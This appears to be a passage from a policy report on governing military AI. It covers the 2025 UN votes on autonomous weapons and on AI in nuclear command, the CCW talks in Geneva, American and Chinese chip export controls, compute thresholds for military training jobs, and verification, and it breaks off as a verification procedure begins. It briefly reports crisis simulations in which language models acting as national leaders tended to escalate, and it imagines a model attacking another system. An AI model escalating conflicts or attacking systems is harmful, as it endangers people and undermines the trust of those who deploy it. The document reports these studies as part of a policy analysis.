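UN members vote on disarmament resolutions twice, first in a committee to which every state belongs and then in the full General Assembly. On 1 December 2025, the Assembly voted separately on autonomous weapons and on the wider military use of AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists every state that voted against or abstained. A state not listed almost certainly voted in favour, but it may have been absent, since 16 of the 193 members did not vote on either text.

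The UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The Assembly asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

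Resolution 80/58, on military AI, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It set up the informal exchanges held in Geneva in June 2026. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored the resolution, and Bruun and colleagues list Pakistan, Türkiye, Ukraine, France, Germany and the United Kingdom among the 66 co-sponsors.

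Türkiye co-sponsored the resolution on military AI but abstained on the one on autonomous weapons, most likely because the first only arranged a discussion, while the second pointed towards negotiations on weapons that Turkish firms are developing. Other governments had similar doubts. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records a separate vote of 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions, on the autonomous weapons resolution's paragraph about future negotiations. At least six of the 19 states that opposed that paragraph or abstained on it did neither on the resolution as a whole.

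India voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), but voted in favour of the 2025 resolution. In its explanation of the vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. The text had also become easier to accept, because the 2024 resolution ordered two days of consultations in New York, outside the CCW, while the 2025 one encouraged further exchanges.

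Israel moved the other way, abstaining in 2023 and 2024 and voting against the resolution in 2025, when the United States also switched from support to opposition. Bruun and colleagues attribute both shifts partly to the new American administration and greater geopolitical tension, and partly to each country's objections to the wording. From 2024 to 2025, opponents rose from 3 to 6 and abstentions fell from 15 to 7. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) gives the 2024 totals.

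Israel's votes may reflect its alliance with the United States as much as its own military AI. The UN's summary of that day's meeting lists the United States as an opponent of seven resolutions, and Israel opposed all seven. Israel had its own reasons to oppose the two on nuclear weapons in the Middle East, but two others were about outer space. Israel might well have voted with the United States on autonomous weapons even if it had none of its own.

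### AI in nuclear command

The Assembly also voted for the first time on AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. In Resolution 80/23 it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* lists dangers including shorter decision times, biased or invented outputs, and break-ins by an enemy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* adds that false data could mislead such a system and cause a hasty launch.

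The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and Israel voted against, as did the United States, Russia and North Korea. India and Pakistan abstained along with China, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. No state with nuclear weapons voted in favour, compared with 73 per cent of the other states that took part.

India (2025) said that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It abstained, arguing that the subject was complex, that states did not share an understanding of the concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command systems, and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. The disagreement is therefore mostly about scope, since India accepts human control of the launch decision but does not want a general rule covering the sensors, software and communications that inform it.

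India has a point that better warning software could prevent a mistaken launch. But its promise that a human will make the decision offers limited protection, because a leader could still decide within minutes on the basis of a false alert. India and Pakistan need a shared rule about alerts at least as much as one about the final order, and neither asked for one in this vote. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move to reduce risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

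### Reasons for and against binding limits

#### India

India, Japan and Singapore are among the states that want to keep the word "identify" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. They want it partly to exclude guided missiles from the talks, and they also say that identification is essential to the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

This narrower definition might exclude a crude weapon and include a more careful one. If a drone attacks anything warm within a square kilometre, a lawyer could argue that it selects targets without identifying them, since it can't tell soldiers from animals. India presumably doesn't want to protect such drones, but the example shows why most states in Geneva think selection already covers identification.

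India also objects on legal grounds. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons, and India was one of nine states to abstain on that paragraph. On the military AI resolution, India (2025) stated that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, which it says humanitarian law governs. Human rights law is much stricter about killing than humanitarian law, which allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. Accepting human rights obligations in armed conflict would therefore restrict far more than the use of AI.

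India's record on landmines suggests what rules on autonomous weapons it might accept. It has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and it abstained on the 2025 resolution supporting that treaty. But it has joined the CCW's protocol on mines, which restricts but does not fully ban them, and it praises the protocol for taking account of the defence needs of countries with long borders. A similar protocol on autonomous weapons, with restrictions India finds acceptable and a veto over the wording, is probably the most it would sign. India generally favours consensus. In the same session as the landmine resolution, it asked for a vote on a paragraph about a new group on verifying nuclear disarmament because it wanted the group to work by consensus.

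#### Israel

In Geneva, Israel joined China, Russia and the United States in insisting that the talks cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Most states want to delete the word because it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested adding that the definition still covers weapons whose use does not cause death. Israel and the United States initially supported this, so the two sides may have been able to settle the dispute.

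Israel and India also had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states have accepted. They asked whether it would require human control at every stage of design, deployment and use. The answer matters for Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone, which people control when they program it and choose where to launch it, but not at the moment of attack. The Harpy might meet the standard if control at the earlier stages is enough, but it would not if a person must confirm each target.

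None of these Geneva disputes concerns decision-support systems such as Gospel and Lavender, so Israel could accept a CCW protocol in full and keep using both as it does now.

#### Pakistan

Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, before the Geneva talks began. It agrees with Austria and the ICRC that humanitarian law already requires human control and judgement, even though no treaty spells this out. The United States says that control and judgement are useful guidance for obeying the law, but not legal requirements. If Pakistan is right, a new protocol would mainly clarify a duty that every state already has, and a government could not avoid that duty by refusing to sign.

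Pakistan's position also suits its interests. India has a much larger defence budget and software industry, so a limit that both kept would constrain India more. Pakistan also loses nothing by supporting binding rules while others block them. The Sivrisinek, the attack drone it is developing with Türkiye, is supposed to detect targets automatically. If a treaty restricted that, Pakistan would have to choose between the treaty and the feature.

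Pakistan buys 80 per cent of its imported weapons from China but has taken its own line on rules for military AI. China abstained on Resolution 80/57 and did not sign the A Coruña text. Pakistan signed the text, co-sponsored the military AI resolution and hosted a regional consultation for REAIM in Islamabad in June 2025. These rules do not yet bind anyone, so Pakistan's support for them may not show how far it would differ from China on binding ones.

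### The Geneva talks, 2025–2026

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 parties to the CCW, saying they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons based on the existing draft. Of the eleven middle powers, only Pakistan, France and Germany were among them. The statement left open whether the instrument should be legally binding, so joining it did not commit a party to supporting a binding treaty.

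Two months later the United Kingdom spoke at the UN for 15 states, including South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Poland. According to a United Nations transcript, they insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and not prejudge the nature of the outcome. Türkiye and Poland still abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. Bulgaria, Finland and Sweden belonged to both groups, which shows how much the groups could still agree on as long as nobody mentioned legal force.

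At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, members had to decide what their experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year.

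Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the UN talks and blocked formal sessions all week. Delegates met informally instead, according to *UN talks fail to agree rules for 'killer robots'* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report that draws on Politico and NPR. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

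Delegates reached a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. Experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. A Brazilian diplomat said supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it.

The British group had asked a year earlier for talks inside the CCW with the legal form undecided, and it got almost exactly that. This doesn't prove that its members secured the result, because Russia rejects any new instrument and could have refused a treaty even if all 15 states had demanded one. Russia said at the UN that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, needs no updating, and should not give way to "artificial bans".

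The evidence that middle powers resisted is also second-hand, since it comes from one bloc's diplomats describing the private positions of others. "Resisted" could mean anything from threatening a veto to asking for softer wording, and British officials might say they only wanted to keep the question open. But the account fits what the British group said in public, so it is probably right in outline.

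Middle powers that dislike binding rules can also let Russia and the United States take the blame for blocking them. If the United States changed its mind and Russia gave way, Britain, South Korea, Turkey and Israel would have to decide whether to use their own vetoes, and nobody knows whether they would. Poland or Turkey can abstain in New York with little consequence, but blocking a treaty alone in front of 127 other states would be embarrassing, and some governments that object in private would probably give in.

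### Whether an advanced programme predicts opposition

The table compares the eleven states' positions. "For or absent" means the UN does not list the state among the opponents or abstainers. "Not against" in the nuclear column means the state voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

| State | REAIM text, 2026 | Autonomous weapons (80/57) | Military AI (80/58) | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | CCW talks, 2025–26 |
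|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Did not sign | For | For | Abstained | Did not join the 42; wants talks kept in the CCW |
| Pakistan | Signed | For or absent | Co-sponsor | Abstained | Joined the 42; wants binding limits |
| Israel | Did not sign | Against | Against | Against | Reportedly resisted binding rules |
| Türkiye | Signed | Abstained | Co-sponsor | Not against | Reportedly resisted binding rules |
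| South Korea | Signed | For or absent | Lead sponsor | Not against | Reportedly resisted binding rules |
| Ukraine | Signed | For or absent | Co-sponsor | Not against | Did not join the 42 |
| France | Signed | For or absent | Co-sponsor | Against | Joined the 42; wanted a partly binding text |
| Germany | Signed | For or absent | Co-sponsor | Not against | Joined the 42; preferred not to have a binding protocol |
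| United Kingdom | Signed | For or absent | Co-sponsor | Against | Reportedly resisted binding rules |
| UAE | Did not sign | For or absent | For or absent | Not against | Did not join the 42 |
| Saudi Arabia | Did not sign | Abstained | Abstained | Not against | Did not join the 42 |

There is no agreed ranking of military AI programmes, but the size of a country's arms industry is a rough substitute. Seven of the eleven countries are among the world's 25 largest arms exporters: Türkiye, South Korea, Ukraine, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Israel. Two of these seven (Israel and Türkiye) withheld support for the autonomous weapons resolution, as did one of the other four (Saudi Arabia). Those rates are nearly the same, so the UN votes give no sign that advanced arms producers oppose rules more often.

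The reports from Geneva suggest otherwise, since all four of the states that reportedly resisted binding rules are among the seven large exporters. If exporters and non-exporters were equally likely to resist, all four would be exporters about one time in nine (35 of 330 possible combinations), so this is only weak evidence that exporters resist more. India, which is not one of the seven, has also resisted a binding treaty in the past. If it counts as a fifth resister, at least four of the five would be exporters by chance about one time in three.

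Alliances might also explain the pattern. The four resisters and Japan all have close security ties with the United States, which also opposed binding rules. But France and Germany are American allies with large arms industries, and both were willing to negotiate, so neither alliances nor arms industries explain every state's position.

Governments' positions have also changed faster than their military AI programmes. Within two years, India went from voting against the autonomous weapons resolution to voting for it, while its forces were buying drone swarms and writing targeting software. Israel became more hostile to it over the same period. A government's vote seems to depend more on the wording, the forum and relations with Washington than on how much AI its military has.

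In the nuclear vote, by contrast, whether a state had nuclear weapons predicted its position almost perfectly. All nine nuclear-armed states withheld support, including Pakistan, which favours limits on autonomous weapons. Governments appear to accept rules more easily on weapons they might one day use than on systems they already rely on. If that holds for autonomous weapons, support for limits could shrink as more armies come to depend on them. That would be a reason to settle the rules soon, even if they are weaker than the treaty's supporters want.

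People who fear that the spread of military AI will add vetoes are therefore partly right. More states with arms industries now have reason to resist binding limits, but their resistance has not yet changed an outcome. The hopeful view also has some support, since middle powers wrote and sponsored nearly every text under discussion. They have been good at writing texts that other middle powers will sign, but much less successful at getting the great powers to sign.

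### What non-binding texts can change

A non-binding text has most of its effect inside governments. An officer who wants a legal review before the army buys a targeting system can point out that the country has endorsed such reviews abroad. The text also gives states a shared vocabulary, and repeated meetings help officials learn who their counterparts are.

There is some evidence that regular dialogue helps states make progress on governing military AI. Afina reports that states at the 2025 regional consultations described progress since 2024, including new national AI strategies, frameworks for their armed forces, and better practices in procurement and legal review, and she credits the "catalytic effect" of regular dialogue. But the states were describing their own progress to the organisers, and many would have written AI strategies anyway. India launched its ETAI framework in 2024 but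 did not sign the 2026 text.

Signing is also weak evidence of how a state handles its weapons. Türkiye endorsed the A Coruña principles, and its best-known drone maker sells to nearly any customer. Ukraine endorsed them while fielding drones that operators cannot recall after losing the signal. Neither state violated the principles, which do not cover sales and let each state judge its own testing.

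A government that changes its mind can abandon a non-binding declaration. The United States endorsed the REAIM documents of 2023 and 2024 but did not endorse the next one, and it gave no notice or reason. India described the same weakness in pauses in producing nuclear material, which it called "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable" and contrasted with a treaty. The objection applies equally to promises about AI.

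A treaty is harder to leave, but states can still do it. Finland decided to withdraw from the mine-ban treaty because of its border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. It had to notify the other members and wait six months, so its neighbours knew in advance. It also had to defend the decision at the UN. In a prisoner's dilemma, this warning is valuable even if a state eventually leaves.

The newest non-binding text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China,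 Google and Meta did not sign.

Six governments is few compared with the 45 that signed at A Coruña. But for frontier models, the companies' signatures may matter more, because developers decide what to test and usually learn of a failure first. An army that uses an American model to summarise reports would benefit from a quick warning that the model had attacked another system. The Call would not address the small vision models in drones.

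The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when to allow outside testing. The first serious incident at one of the ten companies will be a good test of the Call. The promise will have made a difference if the company tells the other signatories within days, rather than leaving them to read about it in a newspaper, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200's recordings.

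## Whether control of chips survives the spread of military AI

A government can refuse to sign a declaration, but it can't opt out of American export rules if it wants the chips they cover. Those rules give Washington influence over who can train a frontier model, because training one takes tens of thousands of processors working for months. They have almost no effect on who can train a drone's detection model, which an engineer can do on a single processor in a few days.

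### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone can copy software and data, but only a handful of firms can make advanced chips. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, according to Chatham House. American law also covers many chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology can need an American licence, even if it goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to Riyadh.

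Data centres for frontier models are hard to hide because they use so much power. At roughly two kilowatts per processor, including cooling, 100,000 processors draw 200 megawatts, about as much as a small city. The first phase of Stargate UAE is also 200 megawatts.

Regulators can also count chips. The United States measures them in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. *U.S. Moves to Expand AI Export Restrictions*, a newsletter article, equates 507 million TPP with about 32,000 NVIDIA H100 processors, or about 15,800 TPP each. Officials can add up these figures for a shipment, a building or a country. The count is most reliable at the time of sale, because a buyer can later move, resell or rent out the chips without officials knowing, unless something inside the chips reports their location.

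### American rules from rationing to promotion

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended its license requirements to other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists 18 allies in the top tier, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which could buy chips without restriction. About 120 countries were in the middle tier, including Israel, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Ukraine and Poland. Pakistan was also in the middle tier, since Linklaters' *From Chips to AI Models* does not list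 it among the embargoed countries.

A White House fact sheet put the cap for a middle-tier country at about 50,000 advanced processors. To get more, a government had to align its export policies with America's, as the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA explains in *Computational Resource Control*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), American officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and deploy the most capable systems.

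CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the caps could backfire by pushing countries towards a rival set of chips and open-source models led by China. It counts India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates among the countries with the most to lose. *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, is less pessimistic, saying that Indian companies could still have obtained all the chips they needed, though the rule would have discouraged investment and drawn talent elsewhere.

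Nobody found out who was right, because BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule and write a replacement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that on the same day BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law. The warning made the obvious Chinese alternative riskier for any firm that also does business with the United States, though probably not for Pakistan's armed forces.

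Washington then began to promote exports of the AI technology it had planned to ration. Ariga describes a 2025 executive order that created an AI Exports Program to sell "full-stack American AI technology packages", which include everything from cloud infrastructure to applications. Unlike a cap on computing power, these packages give a country more of it, but on systems that American companies maintain and update. In principle, Washington can then influence a customer for as long as the customer needs that support.

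BIS submitted a replacement rule for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Some exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, and on 31 May BIS clarified one of them in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. A Chinese company's data centre in Pakistan or the Gulf therefore needs one, but the guidance added no requirement for Indian or Israeli companies. The directive that shut off Fable 5 came twelve days later and covered access to models, not chip sales.

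In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from two restricted country groups to the group that gets the most favourable treatment. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the change widened exceptions to licensing, which still depend on American approval of each recipient by name. Press reports nevertheless called this licence-free trade.

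### The November 2026 rule

The tier rule's replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the tier rule and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also restores the older licence requirements for certain country groups and drops the tier rule's controls on model weights.

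The biggest change is to the rules on renting chips. Until November, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could often use them over the internet in another country's data centre. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that earlier American controls did not prevent this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count together, and the requirement also applies if an owner takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Services used only to recommend products or posts are exempt.

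BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the export system. A middle power that hosts American chips must therefore police its own data centres for Washington. These measures do not cover the host country's own army, which can use chips in a national data centre to compile target lists without breaking the November rule.

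The next table shows whether each state needed a licence to buy advanced chips. The last column is an interpretation of how the restored rules apply to the country groups, and BIS could quickly change the rules or the groups.

| State | Late 2023 | Tier rule of January 2025, never enforced | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Capped | Apparently not |
| Pakistan | Yes | Capped | Yes |
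| Israel | Apparently not, as a favoured partner | Capped | Apparently not |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Capped | Apparently not, after its July promotion |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Capped | Yes |

The United Arab Emirates' rise in three years owed little to its use of AI in war. Chatham House attributes the country's good relations with Washington to its capital, energy and location, which it used to gain access to American systems. Export controls can carry safety conditions, but so far Washington has used them mainly to keep computing power from China and to reward partners.

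Pax Silica shows the same priorities. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including Japan, South Korea, Kazakhstan and the European Union, which joined in June after initial French opposition. Israel, Qatar and the Emirates signed in January and India in February. Pakistan was not among the early members. Singapore was one of the first members and now needs licences, so signing doesn't guarantee easy access to chips.

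### China's draft controls

China has begun to build its own system of export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

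The draft matters most to Pakistan. If its army wanted a Chinese firm to install a restricted model at a base with no outside connection, Beijing could refuse or set conditions. The draft makes an exception for remote access, but an army is unlikely to run secret work through a Chinese website. Pakistan could still download models that Chinese developers have already published.

India, Israel and the Gulf states buy little or no military AI directly from China, so the draft affects them mainly through open-weight models. The Emirates, for example, has already built on Alibaba's Qwen and could keep the version it has. If the new licensing led Chinese developers to publish fewer models, all these states would have fewer good ones to adapt. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, so a large drop in published models is far from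 certain.

### How much computing power these states have

National computing figures are hard to compare because governments count different chips and often announce more than they build. The table converts publicly known figures into NVIDIA H100s, counting each of the company's newer Blackwell processors as about two and a half. The last column shows how long a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take on that many H100s, assuming each sustains 3 × 10^14 operations per second, about a third of its advertised speed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its database of notable models that xAI used this much computation to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

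| Computing capacity | Processors | Roughly equal to | Time to train a Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis, 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 H100s | 3 months |
| G42 (Emirates) or Humain (Saudi Arabia), each, as authorised in November 2025 | 35,000 Blackwells | 87,500 H100s | 7 months |
| India's shared national pool | 38,000 of several types | at most 38,000 H100s | 17 months |
| Israel's national supercomputer, as Nebius offered it | 4,000 Blackwells | 10,000 H100s | 5 years |

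These times understate how far behind the middle powers are. India's pool is spread over many sites and users, so it can't work as one machine. The Gulf companies intend to rent out much of their capacity, so a government would have to turn away paying customers for months to train one model. Grok 4 is also more than a year old, and the leading American companies have kept building. Brookings expects five of them to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the European Union's programme for up to seven large AI data centres totals about €30 billion.

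Even so, if either Gulf company received its full chip allowance and used it for a single purpose, it would have enough hardware to repeat a leading 2025 training run within a year, though it would probably lack the engineers.

### Three training jobs

Armies rarely need to train anything as large as Grok 4. An army that wants a model to help analysts sort intercepted messages and reports can download an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on its own material. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, equivalent to about 7,500 books, therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion operations, or about 4 × 10^20.

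The army also wants its drones to recognise vehicles. A medium-sized version of YOLO11, a widely used family of detection models, needs about 68 billion operations to process one image, according to its developer, Ultralytics. Training takes about three times as many per image, because the computer must also work out how to correct each mistake. Training the model on Ukraine's Avengers collection of five million images and frames, with each shown 100 times, would require about 10^20 operations (5 million × 100 × 3 × 68 billion).

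| Job | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model of 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3,300 years |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model for intelligence work | 4 × 10^20 | one day |
| Train a drone's detection model | 10^20 | six hours |

The table uses 16 H100s because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep that many outside a monitored site. The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require governments to report those above 10^22. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25. The frontier run is far above all these thresholds. Fine-tuning takes about 1/25 of the compute that would have to be reported, and training the drone model takes 1/100.

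A regulator could lower the limit to 10^20 operations to catch the drone model, but one H100 performs that many in about four days, so the limit would also cover university laboratories, hospitals and many small companies. The abandoned tier rule would also have missed both military jobs. It exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced processors from licensing, and that many H100s could in theory finish the fine-tuning in a quarter of an hour.

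Fine-tuning a larger model, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on the same billion tokens would take up to 1.7 × 10^22 operations, just enough to require reporting under the draft treaty. The true figure is probably much lower, because models of that size usually use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Limits on military systems only

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, suggest that states limit computing power for military AI and leave other uses alone. This might avoid burdening civilians. They define military systems as those that national armed forces develop, operate or use. Participating countries would monitor one another's military computing, as states have monitored nuclear activities, with safeguards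 against tampering.

They expect such limits to face less opposition than limits on all frontier models, which raise worries about innovation, privacy and the concentration of power. They also hypothesize, but have not tested, that computing power is more closely related to particular risks in military AI than in AI generally. They propose research on how computing power affects the capabilities of autonomous weapons, tactical decision-making and strategic planning. If the relationship proves strong, they think the monitoring system could provide the technical basis for verifiable arms control agreements.

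The hypothesis is plausible for strategic planning. A system that can plan a campaign or advise on escalation probably needs a large general-purpose model. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, acting as national leaders in simulated crises, all tended to escalate. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. These experiments are a good reason to keep such models away from command decisions. But they don't show that models trained with more computing power escalate more, which is the evidence needed to justify a limit on computing power.

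For drones, more computing power could easily reduce the danger. A detection model trained on more images for longer will usually mistake fewer ambulances for troop carriers. If a treaty limited an army to 10^19 training operations, the army could still launch its drones, but their software would make more mistakes. The danger depends much more on whether a person approves the target and how large an area the drone may search. Much of the harm from Lavender likewise came from the length of its list and the 20-second checks, neither of which depended on computing power.

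A military-only limit also needs a rule for counting computation done by others. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took about 6 × 10^24 operations. An army that fine-tunes the model adds less than a ten-thousandth of that. If the treaty counts only the army's own computation, nearly every fine-tuned model falls below the limit. If it also counts Meta's, a fine-tuned model that summarises maintenance reports exceeds the limit, as does one that chooses targets.

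States could also move training to a civilian company and deliver the finished model to the army. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge a similar difficulty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system partly because most biological research has both civilian and military uses. They expect military AI to be harder still. Their proposal would work best for very large models built specifically for armed forces, and few middle powers have the chips to build one.

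### Frontier models

Chips will probably remain a strong point of control over frontier models for several years. Only a few firms make the essential machines and processors, and no middle power can replace them soon. The November rule also makes it harder for states under licensing to get around the controls by designing their own chips, because it limits how their designers can show a foreign factory that an advanced chip is not meant for AI data centres. This would hinder a Pakistani or Saudi designer but apparently not an Indian one.

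Better methods will gradually weaken this control. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that required 5 × 10^26 operations would require only 10^24, the draft treaty's ban threshold, after about nine halvings, or six years. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the range is roughly four to ten years, and AI systems that help with research could shorten it.

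Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Chatham House recommends it to middle powers as a cheaper route to useful AI. The small model gains only some of the large one's abilities, but these can include dangerous ones, and it doesn't need a large training run. A limit on training runs is therefore better at delaying the most capable systems than at keeping their abilities from spreading afterwards.

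The political will to restrict chip exports may run out before the technical advantage does. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy to consider some chip exports to China case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). If the United States lets its main rival buy chips, it will struggle to persuade India or Saudi Arabia that it restricts their access for safety reasons.

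### Battlefield systems

Chip controls do little to limit a state's ability to build and use AI for drones, target lists and sensor fusion. A single H100 can train a useful detector in days, and a gaming card might do it in about seven weeks. The finished model runs on a small onboard computer, of the kind Russia obtained for a missile despite sanctions.

Chip controls can still slow some military uses of AI. An army that wants a large language model to read every intercepted call needs many processors running all day, and so might one that uses AI agents to plan operations or attack networks. Limits on computing power are most likely to affect armies in these uses, because the demand for chips continues after training ends. South Korea has about 500 processors against an estimated need of 50,000, which shows how a shortage can hold back even the army of a US ally.

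### Sovereign data centres on licensed chips

Middle powers are building national data centres with American processors. Japan plans one with about 27,500 of NVIDIA's newest Rubin chips to train models for robots and industry. Brookings points out that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction, whatever Japan trains on it. On that view, each sovereign data centre extends American control, because its owner needs repairs, software and the next generation of chips, and under the November rule must also screen its customers.

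But the chips already delivered will keep working if the relationship fails, and they become more useful as methods improve. If Humain's 35,000 processors could train a Grok 4 in seven months with 2025 methods, halving the computation needed three times over two years would cut that to about a month. The data centre would fall behind the American frontier but get closer to any fixed level of capability that a safety agreement might prohibit.

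Data centres built with a supplier's chips give it influence over its customers, at least while they want more chips. But they set back a government trying to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, and it can't easily reverse that. Washington's control depends heavily on who operates the data centre. If an American company runs it, as American companies will run part of Stargate UAE, Washington can order the company to cut off a user. But it can only threaten to withhold future deliveries if the host country's state company owns and runs the data centre.

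The best time to set safety conditions is before the chips ship. The United States could license large sales on condition that the buyer reports big training runs and lets outsiders test the resulting models. The buyers that most want American chips would have strong reasons to accept. This condition would cover frontier training in the Gulf and perhaps in India, but not a drone workshop with one processor.

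## Whether agreements can be verified with more parties

If chip buyers must report their large training runs, someone has to check the reports, and a treaty would also need checking. Inspectors could probably check large runs at declared data centres now, if governments let them in. More parties would add less work than one might expect, as long as one inspectorate served them all. The harder problems are small hidden clusters, states that refuse to join, and weapons, for which nobody has a convincing method.

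### Checking a declared data centre

Most proposals rely on computing power because it is hard to hide. In the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers add that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: making sure that known chips obey the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that nobody has declared. For the first two jobs, a typical procedure would have four steps:

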